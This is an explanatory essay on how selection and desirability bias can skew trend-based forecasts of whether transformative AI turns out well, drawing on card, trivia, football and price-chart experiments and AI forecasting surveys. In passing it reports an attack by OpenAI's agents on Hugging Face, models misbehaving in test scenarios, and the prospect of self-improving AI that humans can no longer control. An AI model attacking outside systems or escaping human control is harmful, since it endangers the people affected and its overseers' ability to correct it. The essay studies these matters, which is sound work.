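# Selection bias in trend-based forecasts of how transformative AI will turn out

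## What these forecasts are and where selection can enter

A trend-based forecast is a prediction made by extending a measured series into the future. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) extend something researchers have tracked for a few years, such as the length of the tasks AI systems can finish or how often the systems misbehave in tests. Some forecasters conclude from these trends that the arrival of very powerful AI will go well for humanity, and others conclude that it will go badly.

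Selection bias threatens both conclusions. It arises when the evidence a person sees differs systematically from the evidence as a whole. A forecaster who hopes for a good outcome may count only the series that favour it and report the hope as a prediction. Wanting an outcome may also make it seem more likely, an effect psychologists call desirability bias. Even without wishful thinking, selection skews what the public sees, because some kinds of people take up forecasting more often than others and some kinds of prediction spread more widely.

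### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, was using the phrase this way by 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than any change the Black Death or the two world wars produced.

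Even so, "transformative" remains loosely defined. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but had few economic uses, electricity transformed daily life, and the industrial revolution changed the course of economic growth. Two forecasters can both predict "transformative" AI but expect very different outcomes if one is thinking of electricity and the other of the industrial revolution.

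Transformative AI is also defined by its effects on humanity, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do, as the reference entry *Transformative AI* on the forum LessWrong explains. The effects can be good or bad, so an AI that killed most people would count as transformative.

A benign transition is the arrival of transformative AI without a catastrophe and with people broadly better off. Each forecast needs a more exact definition than this, and forecasters count different things. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. It also reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at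 25%. These figures do not conflict, since things can go really badly without human extinction. For the same reason, subtracting Dalrymple's figure from 100% does not give the probability of a benign transition, because the remainder includes worlds of mass poverty and worlds under a dictator whom no one can remove.

### From capability to outcome

A capability forecast concerns what AI will be able to do, and when. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, contains an unusually clear example. METR, the AI testing organisation where Cotra now works, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In January 2026 the longest horizon on record was about five hours, at a 50% success rate. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend implied somewhat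 less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and made 24 hours her median guess, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She could tell this early because her forecast specified the data series, the growth rate, the range and the date.

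An outcome forecast concerns whether the arrival of transformative AI goes well. No series measures that, because the event has not happened. Anyone who gets from a trend to an outcome has therefore added a premise. Written out in full, the hopeful version of the argument runs:

1. A measured series has moved in a certain direction and will go on doing so.
2. If it goes on doing so, the transition will be benign.
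3. So the transition will be benign.

The data bear on the first line. The second line is the extra premise, and forecasters often leave it unstated. Those who expect a good outcome cite four main kinds of trend:

- Misalignment scores, which measure how often a model misbehaves in test scenarios, have fallen across recent releases.
- Firms and households adopt AI gradually, which gives institutions time to adjust.
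- AI has so far had small effects on total employment.
- Engineers and regulators made earlier dangerous technologies, such as passenger aircraft, much safer over time.

Those who expect a bad one cite three:

- AI systems complete ever longer tasks, with a doubling time for some software work that Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts at roughly seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024.
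- AI systems have caused real incidents, among them the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, after which safety work at OpenAI grew faster, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).
- Society is not getting ready for AI, which is the worst news in the survey of the field by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026).

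Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), relies on falling misalignment scores in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) but acknowledges the missing premise. Today's models are not superhuman, so researchers can still read and understand what they produce. Once researchers can't, he expects that many current methods will no longer work as they do now. He thinks people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a model that they can trust and that matches them at alignment research, then leave the rest to it. Barak agrees that alignment has been improving but rejects this plan. He thinks progress will take many rounds of experiment, and that companies will meanwhile deploy AI in increasingly high-stakes settings. A commenter on Leike's post also objected that automated researchers built from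 one model would share the same subtle errors, with no independent group to catch them. Another year of falling scores would not resolve either objection.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", divide the rise of a powerful technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in Jotwell describes most generative AI so far as invention, with diffusion a distant goal. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to inferring from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. Gradual arrival helps only if governments and firms use the time, which is a separate premise, and Barak sees little sign that they are doing so.

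Alarming forecasts also combine a trend with a separate premise about the outcome. When METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He added that, at such a speed, one would expect it to go badly and probably kill everyone, though perhaps it would go well. The date comes from extrapolating a series, but the expected deaths depend on a premise about whether people can control such systems, and no capability series can supply that premise.

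An example with invented figures shows how much the premise matters. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a favourable trend will continue, and gives a benign transition a 60% chance if it does and a 30% chance if it does not. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 57%. If new data made the trend certain, the probability would rise only to 60%, and that 60% is the forecaster's original judgement about what happens if the trend continues.

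### Four points of entry

Selection can begin with who becomes a forecaster. According to *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so experts' predictions should lean early for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. In the data the group examined, people working on AGI gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, though the group acknowledged that expertise might explain the gap instead. "Optimistic" here means expecting early dates, which leaves open whether the same selection biases forecasts of how good or bad the outcome will be.

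Who leaves the field may matter as much as who joins it. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. If other researchers leave for the same reason, later surveys of the safety field will find more worry than earlier ones, even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Surveys can catch part of this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) collected predictions from 2,778 researchers and looked for bias in who took part, but that check cannot cover people who never joined the field or had already left it.

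The forecaster then chooses a data series. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who think AI is a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators, while those who expect limitless prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. The choice can change the forecast a great deal. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths at 80% success projected from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with those from records of real research work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

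Forecasters are also limited to the series that companies release. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said this was to keep the information from speeding up other developers. That motive has nothing to do with making the future look good or bad, but the public record is still selective.

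The analyst then makes choices about data, time window, curve and measure that can change the result. One is the required success rate. Depending on that rate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete can fairly be described in hours or in minutes. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At 80% success, Naam puts the task length at 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the agents' favour.

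Selection can also enter through the choice of time window. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* finds horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. After two years, a five-hour horizon would reach 45 hours at the slower rate and 500 at the faster one. Another choice is which models to include in the series. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for sensible reasons, including that some models were no longer available. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph of an Anthropic capability index, which METR had estimated was rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Treating one strong model as a single jump reduced that figure to between 1.6 and 1.7, although dprkay still thought METR was about right on the most recent pace.

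Forecasters also have to choose what to put on the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each added unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Naam notes that about five points on one popular index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so the same models can show linear growth on the index and exponential growth on the horizon. Forecasters can make all of these choices in good faith. *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending* restates the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's point that a researcher's many small decisions can generate false findings without any intent to cheat, a problem they called the "garden of forking paths".

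Last, editors, readers and other forecasters decide which predictions to publish and repeat. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector of predictions will find only early ones. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and very roughly estimated this effect at less than a decade. Repetition narrows the record further. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in January 2024 about the survey of 2,778 researchers repeated variations of one number, a 5% chance of human extinction. These cases show selection for early and alarming forecasts. I found no evidence here that publication favours benign forecasts, though companies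 that sell AI have an obvious motive to repeat those.

An invented example shows how selection can enter at all four points. An engineer joins an AI company because she believes its models will cure diseases. Asked how the transition will go, she looks at the company's misalignment scores rather than its incident log. Five successive models scored 12, 30, 21, 24 and 10%. She drops the first because it was only a research model and the fourth because it was a preview, then fits a straight line to the other three. The line falls 6.5 points per release and reaches zero by the seventh model. A line through all five falls one point per release and does not reach zero until the twenty-third. The company publishes her chart but not a colleague's less striking one, and newspapers report that misaligned AI will soon disappear. Every number in the example is accurate. A worried analyst at a campaign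 group could do the same with the incident log.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here is an example, again with invented numbers:

A given score has a 60% chance of falling this year if the transition will be benign, and a 30% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio of a fall is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, so seeing the score fall changes even odds on a benign transition to two to one.

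Selection lowers that ratio. Suppose the forecaster has ten independent series with those same chances and reports any one that fell. At least one will almost certainly fall in the benign case, but the chance is also about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) in the other case. The report "I found a falling series" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which makes it almost no evidence, yet a reader who sees only the one chart will use a ratio of 2. To recover the true value, the reader needs to know how many series the forecaster could have shown and how she chose among them.

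A selection check is a procedure that prevents or exposes this kind of choosing. The sections on method follow the order in which a forecaster or reviewer would work. The forecaster first states the forecast separately from the hope, then lists the trends, then preregisters the prediction (records it and how it will be judged before seeing the data). Base rates (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases) come next, followed by opponents and scoring.

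## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people predict it

The engineer in the invented example above hoped that AI would cure diseases and then drew a chart that made the future look safe. To show that the hope caused the forecast, someone would have to change what she wants without changing what she knows. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the 1950s, using playing cards, trivia questions, price charts and electric shocks. They have found a clear effect in some settings and none in others.

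### What counts as desirability bias

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, use "desirability bias" only for cases where wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, or not wanting it makes them think it less likely. Overoptimism means rating a good outcome as likelier than the facts warrant, for any reason, so people can be overoptimistic without desirability bias. For example, a person may underestimate her risk of a disease because nobody has told her what causes it, and a roulette player may bet on red because he thinks five blacks in a row make red more likely.

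A correlation between what people want and what they expect does not establish that wanting an outcome makes people predict it. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. A voter who blamed Hoover for the Depression could have preferred Roosevelt and expected him to win for the same reason. Other voters may have come to prefer Roosevelt because they expected him to win. Roosevelt did win, so most of his supporters predicted correctly. Similarly, reading many reassuring test results might lead someone both to trust AI companies and to expect a benign transition, with neither attitude causing the other.

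To isolate the effect of wanting an outcome, experiments assign the desire at random. If a coin toss decides who will gain from an outcome, the two groups start with the same knowledge on average, so a reliable difference between their forecasts must come from what they stand to gain. The experiments exclude outcomes that participants can influence, because a runner who wants to win, for example, may train harder and raise her chances.

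Desirability bias is also narrower than motivated reasoning, the general tendency to reach conclusions one likes. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) find the evidence for motivated reasoning compelling but doubt that it carries over to forecasts. A student who fails a test and decides that the test was a poor one will probably never face proof that she was wrong. A forecaster often will, and knowing that this "moment of truth" is coming may restrain her. Krizan and Windschitl add that people lower their hopes to avoid disappointment, think more critically about an event as it approaches, and sometimes keep quiet about their optimism for fear of jinxing the result. These are reasons to expect less bias in forecasts than in other judgements, and some could even make people too pessimistic.

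### Naming an outcome and giving its probability

Krizan and Windschitl found only 30 experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome and then asked for a forecast. Most followed a design from 1951, in which children drew from packs that contained a known share of picture cards. A picture card earned a point in some packs and lost one in others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it earned a point, and none did if it lost a point. The difference was much smaller among undergraduates who played the same game two years later. Across all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

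Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples totaling 841 adults who predicted the outcome of a game of chance. The odds that a participant predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it meant a gain as when it meant a loss. For example, if 40% of people would predict a card when it meant a loss, about 60% would predict it when it meant a gain. But in nine samples of people who gave a probability or a confidence rating, the average effect was almost exactly zero, and half of the individual effects were in the opposite direction.

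The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants with nothing to lose might predict what they hoped would happen. Later researchers therefore paid people for correct predictions or urged them to be accurate. The ratio was 2.09 in those studies and 2.31 in the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, but there were too few studies to show that accuracy incentives have no effect.

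In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) use the term "biased guessing" to explain why wanting an outcome affects which outcome people predict more than the probability they give it. They argue that people judge the odds realistically but guess in the direction they want when a prediction feels arbitrary. Someone who knows that four cards in ten carry a star, and wants a star, may still predict one because it could well come up. Asked for the probability, she can answer 40% without guessing. Two rival explanations assume more distortion. Wanting a star might make four in ten look like a larger share than it is, or it might lower the amount of evidence a person needs before predicting a star.

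The researchers ran five experiments with undergraduates to separate these explanations. In the basic version, participants predicted which of two markings would be on a card drawn from a deck of ten. Drawing one of the markings won them a dollar, lost them a dollar or had no effect, regardless of their prediction. Each correct prediction earned a further 25 cents. A computer displayed the values so that the experimenter drawing the cards could not hint at the desirable outcome. In the trivia version, a participant might learn that she would win a dollar if the blue whale was louder than the lion, and then have to say which animal was louder. The table gives the percentage of trials on which participants favoured the outcome tied to the money.

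| Task | Outcome pays $1 | No money at stake | Outcome costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the card (15 students) | 68.7 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer a trivia question with some relevant knowledge (39 students) | 57.9 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Answer a trivia question with almost no relevant knowledge (30 students) | 48.3 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| Name the card after the draw (about half of 46 students) | 72.3 | 48.2 | 37.7 |
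| Rate the likelihood of each card after the draw (the other half) | 54.2 | 51.3 | 46.3 |

The differences in the second and last rows could easily be chance. The trivia rows matter most because their uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, not from the shuffle of a deck. People who knew a little about whales and lions mostly followed what they knew. Desire made a clear difference only on questions where people could only guess, such as whether Paris first had a police force in 1667 or 1676. If wanting an answer had distorted how people weighed evidence, it should have affected their answers to the whale question too.

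In the last experiment, 44 students gave both a statistical assessment and a hunch about each card. Wanting an outcome had no reliable effect on their assessments but shifted their hunches toward that outcome.

The samples were small, and some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The researchers enlarged the trivia group after the first results showed no bias there, to make sure they had not missed one. They also found no statistically significant difference in the size of the bias between the very hard questions and the ordinary ones. Still, the finding about probabilities agrees with the pooled result from earlier card games, and it is useful for wording forecast questions. People who think the evidence is balanced may make a hopeful guess when asked "Will the transition be benign, yes or no?", and they have less room to do so when asked for a probability.

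Wanting an outcome biases probability estimates more when the event is something other than a card draw. Krizan and Windschitl found seven experiments on events such as dart games and stock prices, all of which asked for probabilities. The five that reported enough detail had 409 participants and an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally considered small. If the standard deviation of participants' estimates were 15 percentage points, an effect of that size would move the average estimate by three points. Results varied widely. Two experiments on dart games produced large effects, but participants who would win a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points or more in a week gave that movement no higher a probability than those who would win if it didn't.

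One of the seven experiments bears directly on the selection of evidence. Participants would receive $15 if one of two strangers beat the other at estimating numbers of dots. Those who had seen no results gave the stranger they were backing no better odds than other participants did. Those who first learned who had won the first of ten rounds were biased, apparently because they interpreted that result in whichever way suited them. This is a single experiment, and it fits poorly with the trivia results, where some relevant knowledge seemed to protect people from bias. The results may differ because one round out of ten is easy to play up or explain away.

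### What experience changes

Prizes of a dollar may be too small to create the kind of desire that distorts judgement outside a laboratory. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) therefore studied fans of American professional football, who already cared a great deal about who won. Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of every game. The researchers paid up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, plus $50 to the week's best forecaster, and posted everyone's earnings online. They analysed the 386 fans who completed at least 14 weekly surveys, a cutoff they had set in advance.

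These fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, though favourite teams won exactly half their games. Their bias towards their own team was about 19 percentage points, or 16 after the researchers adjusted for team strength, each fan's familiarity with the teams and the bookmakers' predictions. It was as large after four months of results as after four weeks.

Over the season, the fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but they did not become less hopeful overall. Someone can rank outcomes correctly and still rate all the welcome ones too high. Hope may therefore still influence a forecaster's view of how AI will turn out, even if she has a good record of spotting which capabilities will arrive soonest.

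The bias was largest when the game was close. Fans predicted a win for their team about 70% of the time when the bookmakers' odds were even, and about half the time when the odds gave their team only a 30% chance. The card and trivia experiments would suggest less bias in the second case, because the available evidence pointed to a loss. The bias also appeared in the predicted margins, so it did not depend on having to name a winner.

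The fans were not randomly assigned to teams, so some of the problem with the 1932 election figures remains. Massey and colleagues reduced it by showing that the same fan's predictions rose and fell with how much that fan wanted to win that week. They also considered whether fans were making predictions they did not believe out of loyalty. Loyalty alone would not easily explain why the bias shrank when a game was lopsided, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe what people privately believed.

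The study also tests the idea that people make unbiased forecasts when they know they will soon see the result. These fans knew that each prediction would face a public result within days, and they stayed biased for a whole season. The study had no comparison group of fans who never learned the results, so prompt results may have reduced the bias, but they clearly didn't remove it.

### What money for accuracy changes

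Mayraz's experiment in *Wishful Thinking* (2011) is the closest in form to a trend-based forecast, because participants had to extend a line on a chart. He showed 145 Oxford students twelve price histories, adapted from real share prices and relabelled as wheat prices, and asked them to predict the price at a later date. Depending on which session they happened to attend, students were either "farmers", who would earn more if the price was high, or "bakers", who would earn more if it was low. All of them also received a bonus for accuracy.

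Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. This gap is modest, about 4% of the range, but the two groups had looked at identical charts. The gap was £635 on the half of the charts that students found most uncertain and £269 on the rest. It was also larger among students who were more confident in their predictions. This last comparison is statistically weak, but it runs against the guessing account, under which people who felt they were guessing should show the most bias.

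Mayraz then varied the bonus for accuracy. If people weigh the comfort of a hopeful belief against the money it loses them, a larger bonus should make them more realistic. The gap was £298 when a perfect forecast earned £1 and £645 when it earned £5. The apparent increase may be chance, but the results ruled out the fivefold fall that a leading economic model of wishful thinking implied. Five pounds is not much money, and the experiment cannot show what people would do if a bad forecast could lose them a job. According to a later review by Engelmann and colleagues, another team failed to reproduce the main result in 2022 and found a tendency towards pessimism instead.

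Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, suspected that earlier experiments had given mixed results because they offered prizes, whereas people may deceive themselves mainly to calm their fears. In five experiments with 1,714 people, they flashed patterns on a screen and asked which of two types had appeared, one of which carried a threat. In the first experiment, for example, a pattern that leaned right might mean a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, so the only benefit of wrongly reporting a left-leaning pattern was perhaps feeling calmer during those seconds.

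Across the first four experiments, people correctly recognised safe patterns 78.1% of the time and threatening ones 69.8% of the time. The gap was about 4 percentage points among the 60 people who faced shocks, and between 4 and 17 points in three online experiments where the threat was a loss of money. In all four experiments, the gap widened as the patterns became harder to tell apart.

The researchers also raised the bonus for a correct answer from 5p to as much as £10. People took longer and reported concentrating more when the bonus was larger. In the first three experiments this made them neither more accurate nor less biased, because the patterns vanished too quickly for extra effort to help. In the fourth, they had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a field of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, and could count them. The larger bonus reduced the bias among the 38% who said they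 sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who never did. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias at any bonus.

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that money does not make people weigh the downsides of a comforting belief. It helps when it leads them to collect better evidence, which makes the belief harder to hold. This part of the result is less secure than the main comparison, because people chose whether to count, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. But it is consistent with Mayraz's charts, where looking longer would not have revealed the future price.

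In their last experiment, 600 people faced the same possible payments, but half started with money they might lose and half started with nothing and might gain it. Those who might lose money leaned towards the comforting answer by about 14 points, while those who might gain it leaned towards the disappointing one by about 5 points, so hoping for an outcome did not always push people's answers towards it. The researchers suggest that some of the second group were hedging, because reporting the pattern that paid nothing would at least earn them the accuracy bonus if they were right.

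### Which conditions hold for forecasts about AI

In these experiments, ambiguity increased the bias more consistently than any other factor, whether people were judging football odds, price charts or visual patterns. Forecasts of whether transformative AI will turn out well are highly ambiguous, especially in the premise that connects a trend to an outcome, which no data series can settle. If the experiments are a guide, hope should distort forecasters' judgment of that premise more than their reading of the trend.

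Extra effort is also less useful for predicting how a superhuman system will behave. A forecaster can check a misalignment score by reading the test scenarios or running them again, as a participant could count dots, but she has no such way to check her prediction about a future system. Rewards for accuracy may improve her judgement of the score while leaving that prediction as hopeful as before, and if the outcome is decades away, there is no result yet to base a reward on.

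The same distance means that someone who forecasts a benign transition by 2050 may have retired before anyone can say she was wrong. Krizan and Windschitl's reasoning implies that such a forecaster has less to restrain her optimism, and Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found more optimism about hypothetical events than about real ones. But football fans remained biased even with results arriving every week, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of soon being proved wrong restrains people.

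The direction of the bias is also uncertain. A benign transition is both an escape from a threat and a very large gain. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that people favour comforting beliefs when they fear a loss, but may not when they hope for a gain. A forecaster who is frightened of catastrophe might play down the danger to reassure herself, or expect the worst to avoid disappointment. The experiments also don't cover some incentives. A campaigner who raises money by warning of catastrophe wants people to believe it is coming, but doesn't want it to happen. She might mislead the public without any desirability bias, and so might a company that profits from reassuring people.

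None of these studies gives a correction that a reader could apply to an AI forecast. The people who judged cards, trivia and wheat prices were students. The football fans and most of Engelmann and colleagues' participants were older, but they too judged small events that resolved within seconds, hours or days. It would be a mistake to take 19 points off a hopeful researcher's probability because football fans favoured their own teams by that much. No one can randomly assign AI researchers to want a benign transition either, so a study of their forecasts would have the same ambiguity as the figures from 1932.

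## Do AI forecasters predict what they hope for?

If hope shapes forecasts about AI, published forecasts should show signs of it. Researchers first looked for those signs in old predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Later surveys asked people directly how likely and how welcome they found various developments. Many forecasts that gave dates for AI capabilities have also now come due, so anyone can check whether they predicted too much or too little progress.

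### Old predictions of when AI would arrive

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive just before they die. People who think a computer could preserve their minds have a strong reason to want that computer within their lifetimes. Pattie Maes of MIT had reportedly collected public predictions of when such mind uploading would arrive and found that every one matched the year in which the predictor would turn seventy. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that, according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

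If the law held for human-level AI, a 30-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, in predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, ran a different test on an earlier version of the same collection. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put the arrival of AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that range, so the law would explain little of this result.

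AI Impacts treats this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI predictions, but it is evidence only about the wish to escape death. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, and someone who wants it for cheaper medicine or more interesting work has no reason to predict that it will arrive just before she dies. The Maes-Garreau law could still hold for predictions about mind uploading, though the only strong evidence for that is Maes's data, which has been lost.

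Armstrong and Sotala's better-known finding was a mistake. They compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts, found the two sets almost identical, and concluded that nobody seemed to have expertise in predicting when AI would arrive. AI Impacts later noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's public dataset did not record who was an expert. The column they had used to separate the groups recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

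Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. He warned that the data were extremely sparse, but AGI researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, which is what we would see if hope had influenced their predictions.

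Greater knowledge or who chooses to join the field could also explain that gap. AI Impacts treats the gap, about two decades, as a rough upper limit on the bias from who joins, and finds a further gap of several decades between AI researchers and outsiders. The groups with earlier forecasts also make up more of the public record. AI or AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements in the collection since 2000.

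The record of AI predictions leaned toward early dates partly because of how people compiled it. Kurzweil bet the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's opposing one. AI Impacts cites this as an example of ignoring "reverse predictions". This kind of publication bias can occur even when forecasters are not predicting what they hope for.

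In all of this work, "optimistic" means "soon", so a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 counts as an optimist. So nobody can use the two decades to correct a forecast of a benign transition. AI Impacts suggested checking more directly whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it soon.

### Asking how likely and how welcome

A survey from RWTH Aachen University in Germany comes close to that test. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The researchers converted the ratings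 to a scale from −100 to +100.

Experts who thought the developments more likely on average also tended to find them more positive (correlation 0.393, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.54). Differences in how positive experts found the developments account for about 15% of the variation in how likely they thought them. Among the public, the correlation was 0.039, too small to distinguish from zero.

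Desirability bias would produce this pattern, but another result in the same survey fits that explanation less well. If experts played down outcomes they disliked, those who saw more risk should have thought the developments less likely. Among experts, the correlation between perceived risk and likelihood was slightly positive (0.144) and could easily have been chance. Among the public it was clearly positive (0.212), so people who saw more risk tended to think the developments more likely.

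The ratings of individual statements also show that both groups expected plenty of things they did not want.

| In ten years, AI… | Experts: likelihood | Experts: value | Public: likelihood | Public: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | +60.2 | +50.0 | +68.9 | +3.6 |
| supervises our private life | +61.1 | −66.7 | +55.6 | −50.6 |
| divides society | +43.8 | −78.1 | +42.4 | −40.1 |
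| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | −50.8 | +18.1 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −80.8 | −19.8 | −43.4 |

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of the public's answers, compared the 71 statements with one another rather than comparing people. How much the public welcomed a development had almost no relation to how likely they thought it was (a correlation of 0.054). They liked misuse of AI by criminals least of all the outcomes and thought it second most likely.

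The correlation among experts has several possible causes besides hope. People who think AI will be useful and will arrive quickly may be more likely to become AI researchers. Experts may also know that companies and laboratories mostly try to build things people want, which would make welcome developments actually more likely. Chance will have played a part too, because each expert rated a different set of 15 statements. An expert who happened to get statements about self-driving cars and better health care would give higher average ratings for both likelihood and value than one who got statements about human extinction and machines that see people as a threat.

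The sample is also a problem because the researchers recruited experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, and most worked in Germany. Eleven of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The typical participant finished the survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured quick emotional reactions more than considered forecasts. People who have to defend a forecast might try harder to keep their hopes out of it, or they might find better arguments for what they hope.

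The survey also can't show whether respondents' expectations are biased or merely match their hopes, because the outcomes aren't known.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) what will happen in AI by specific dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. Experts also disagreed a great deal, and differences between them made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

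In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with events up to October 2026. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he joined the panel that August. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

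| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at end of 2026 | Todd: 23%; average lower | 53% at end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
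| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

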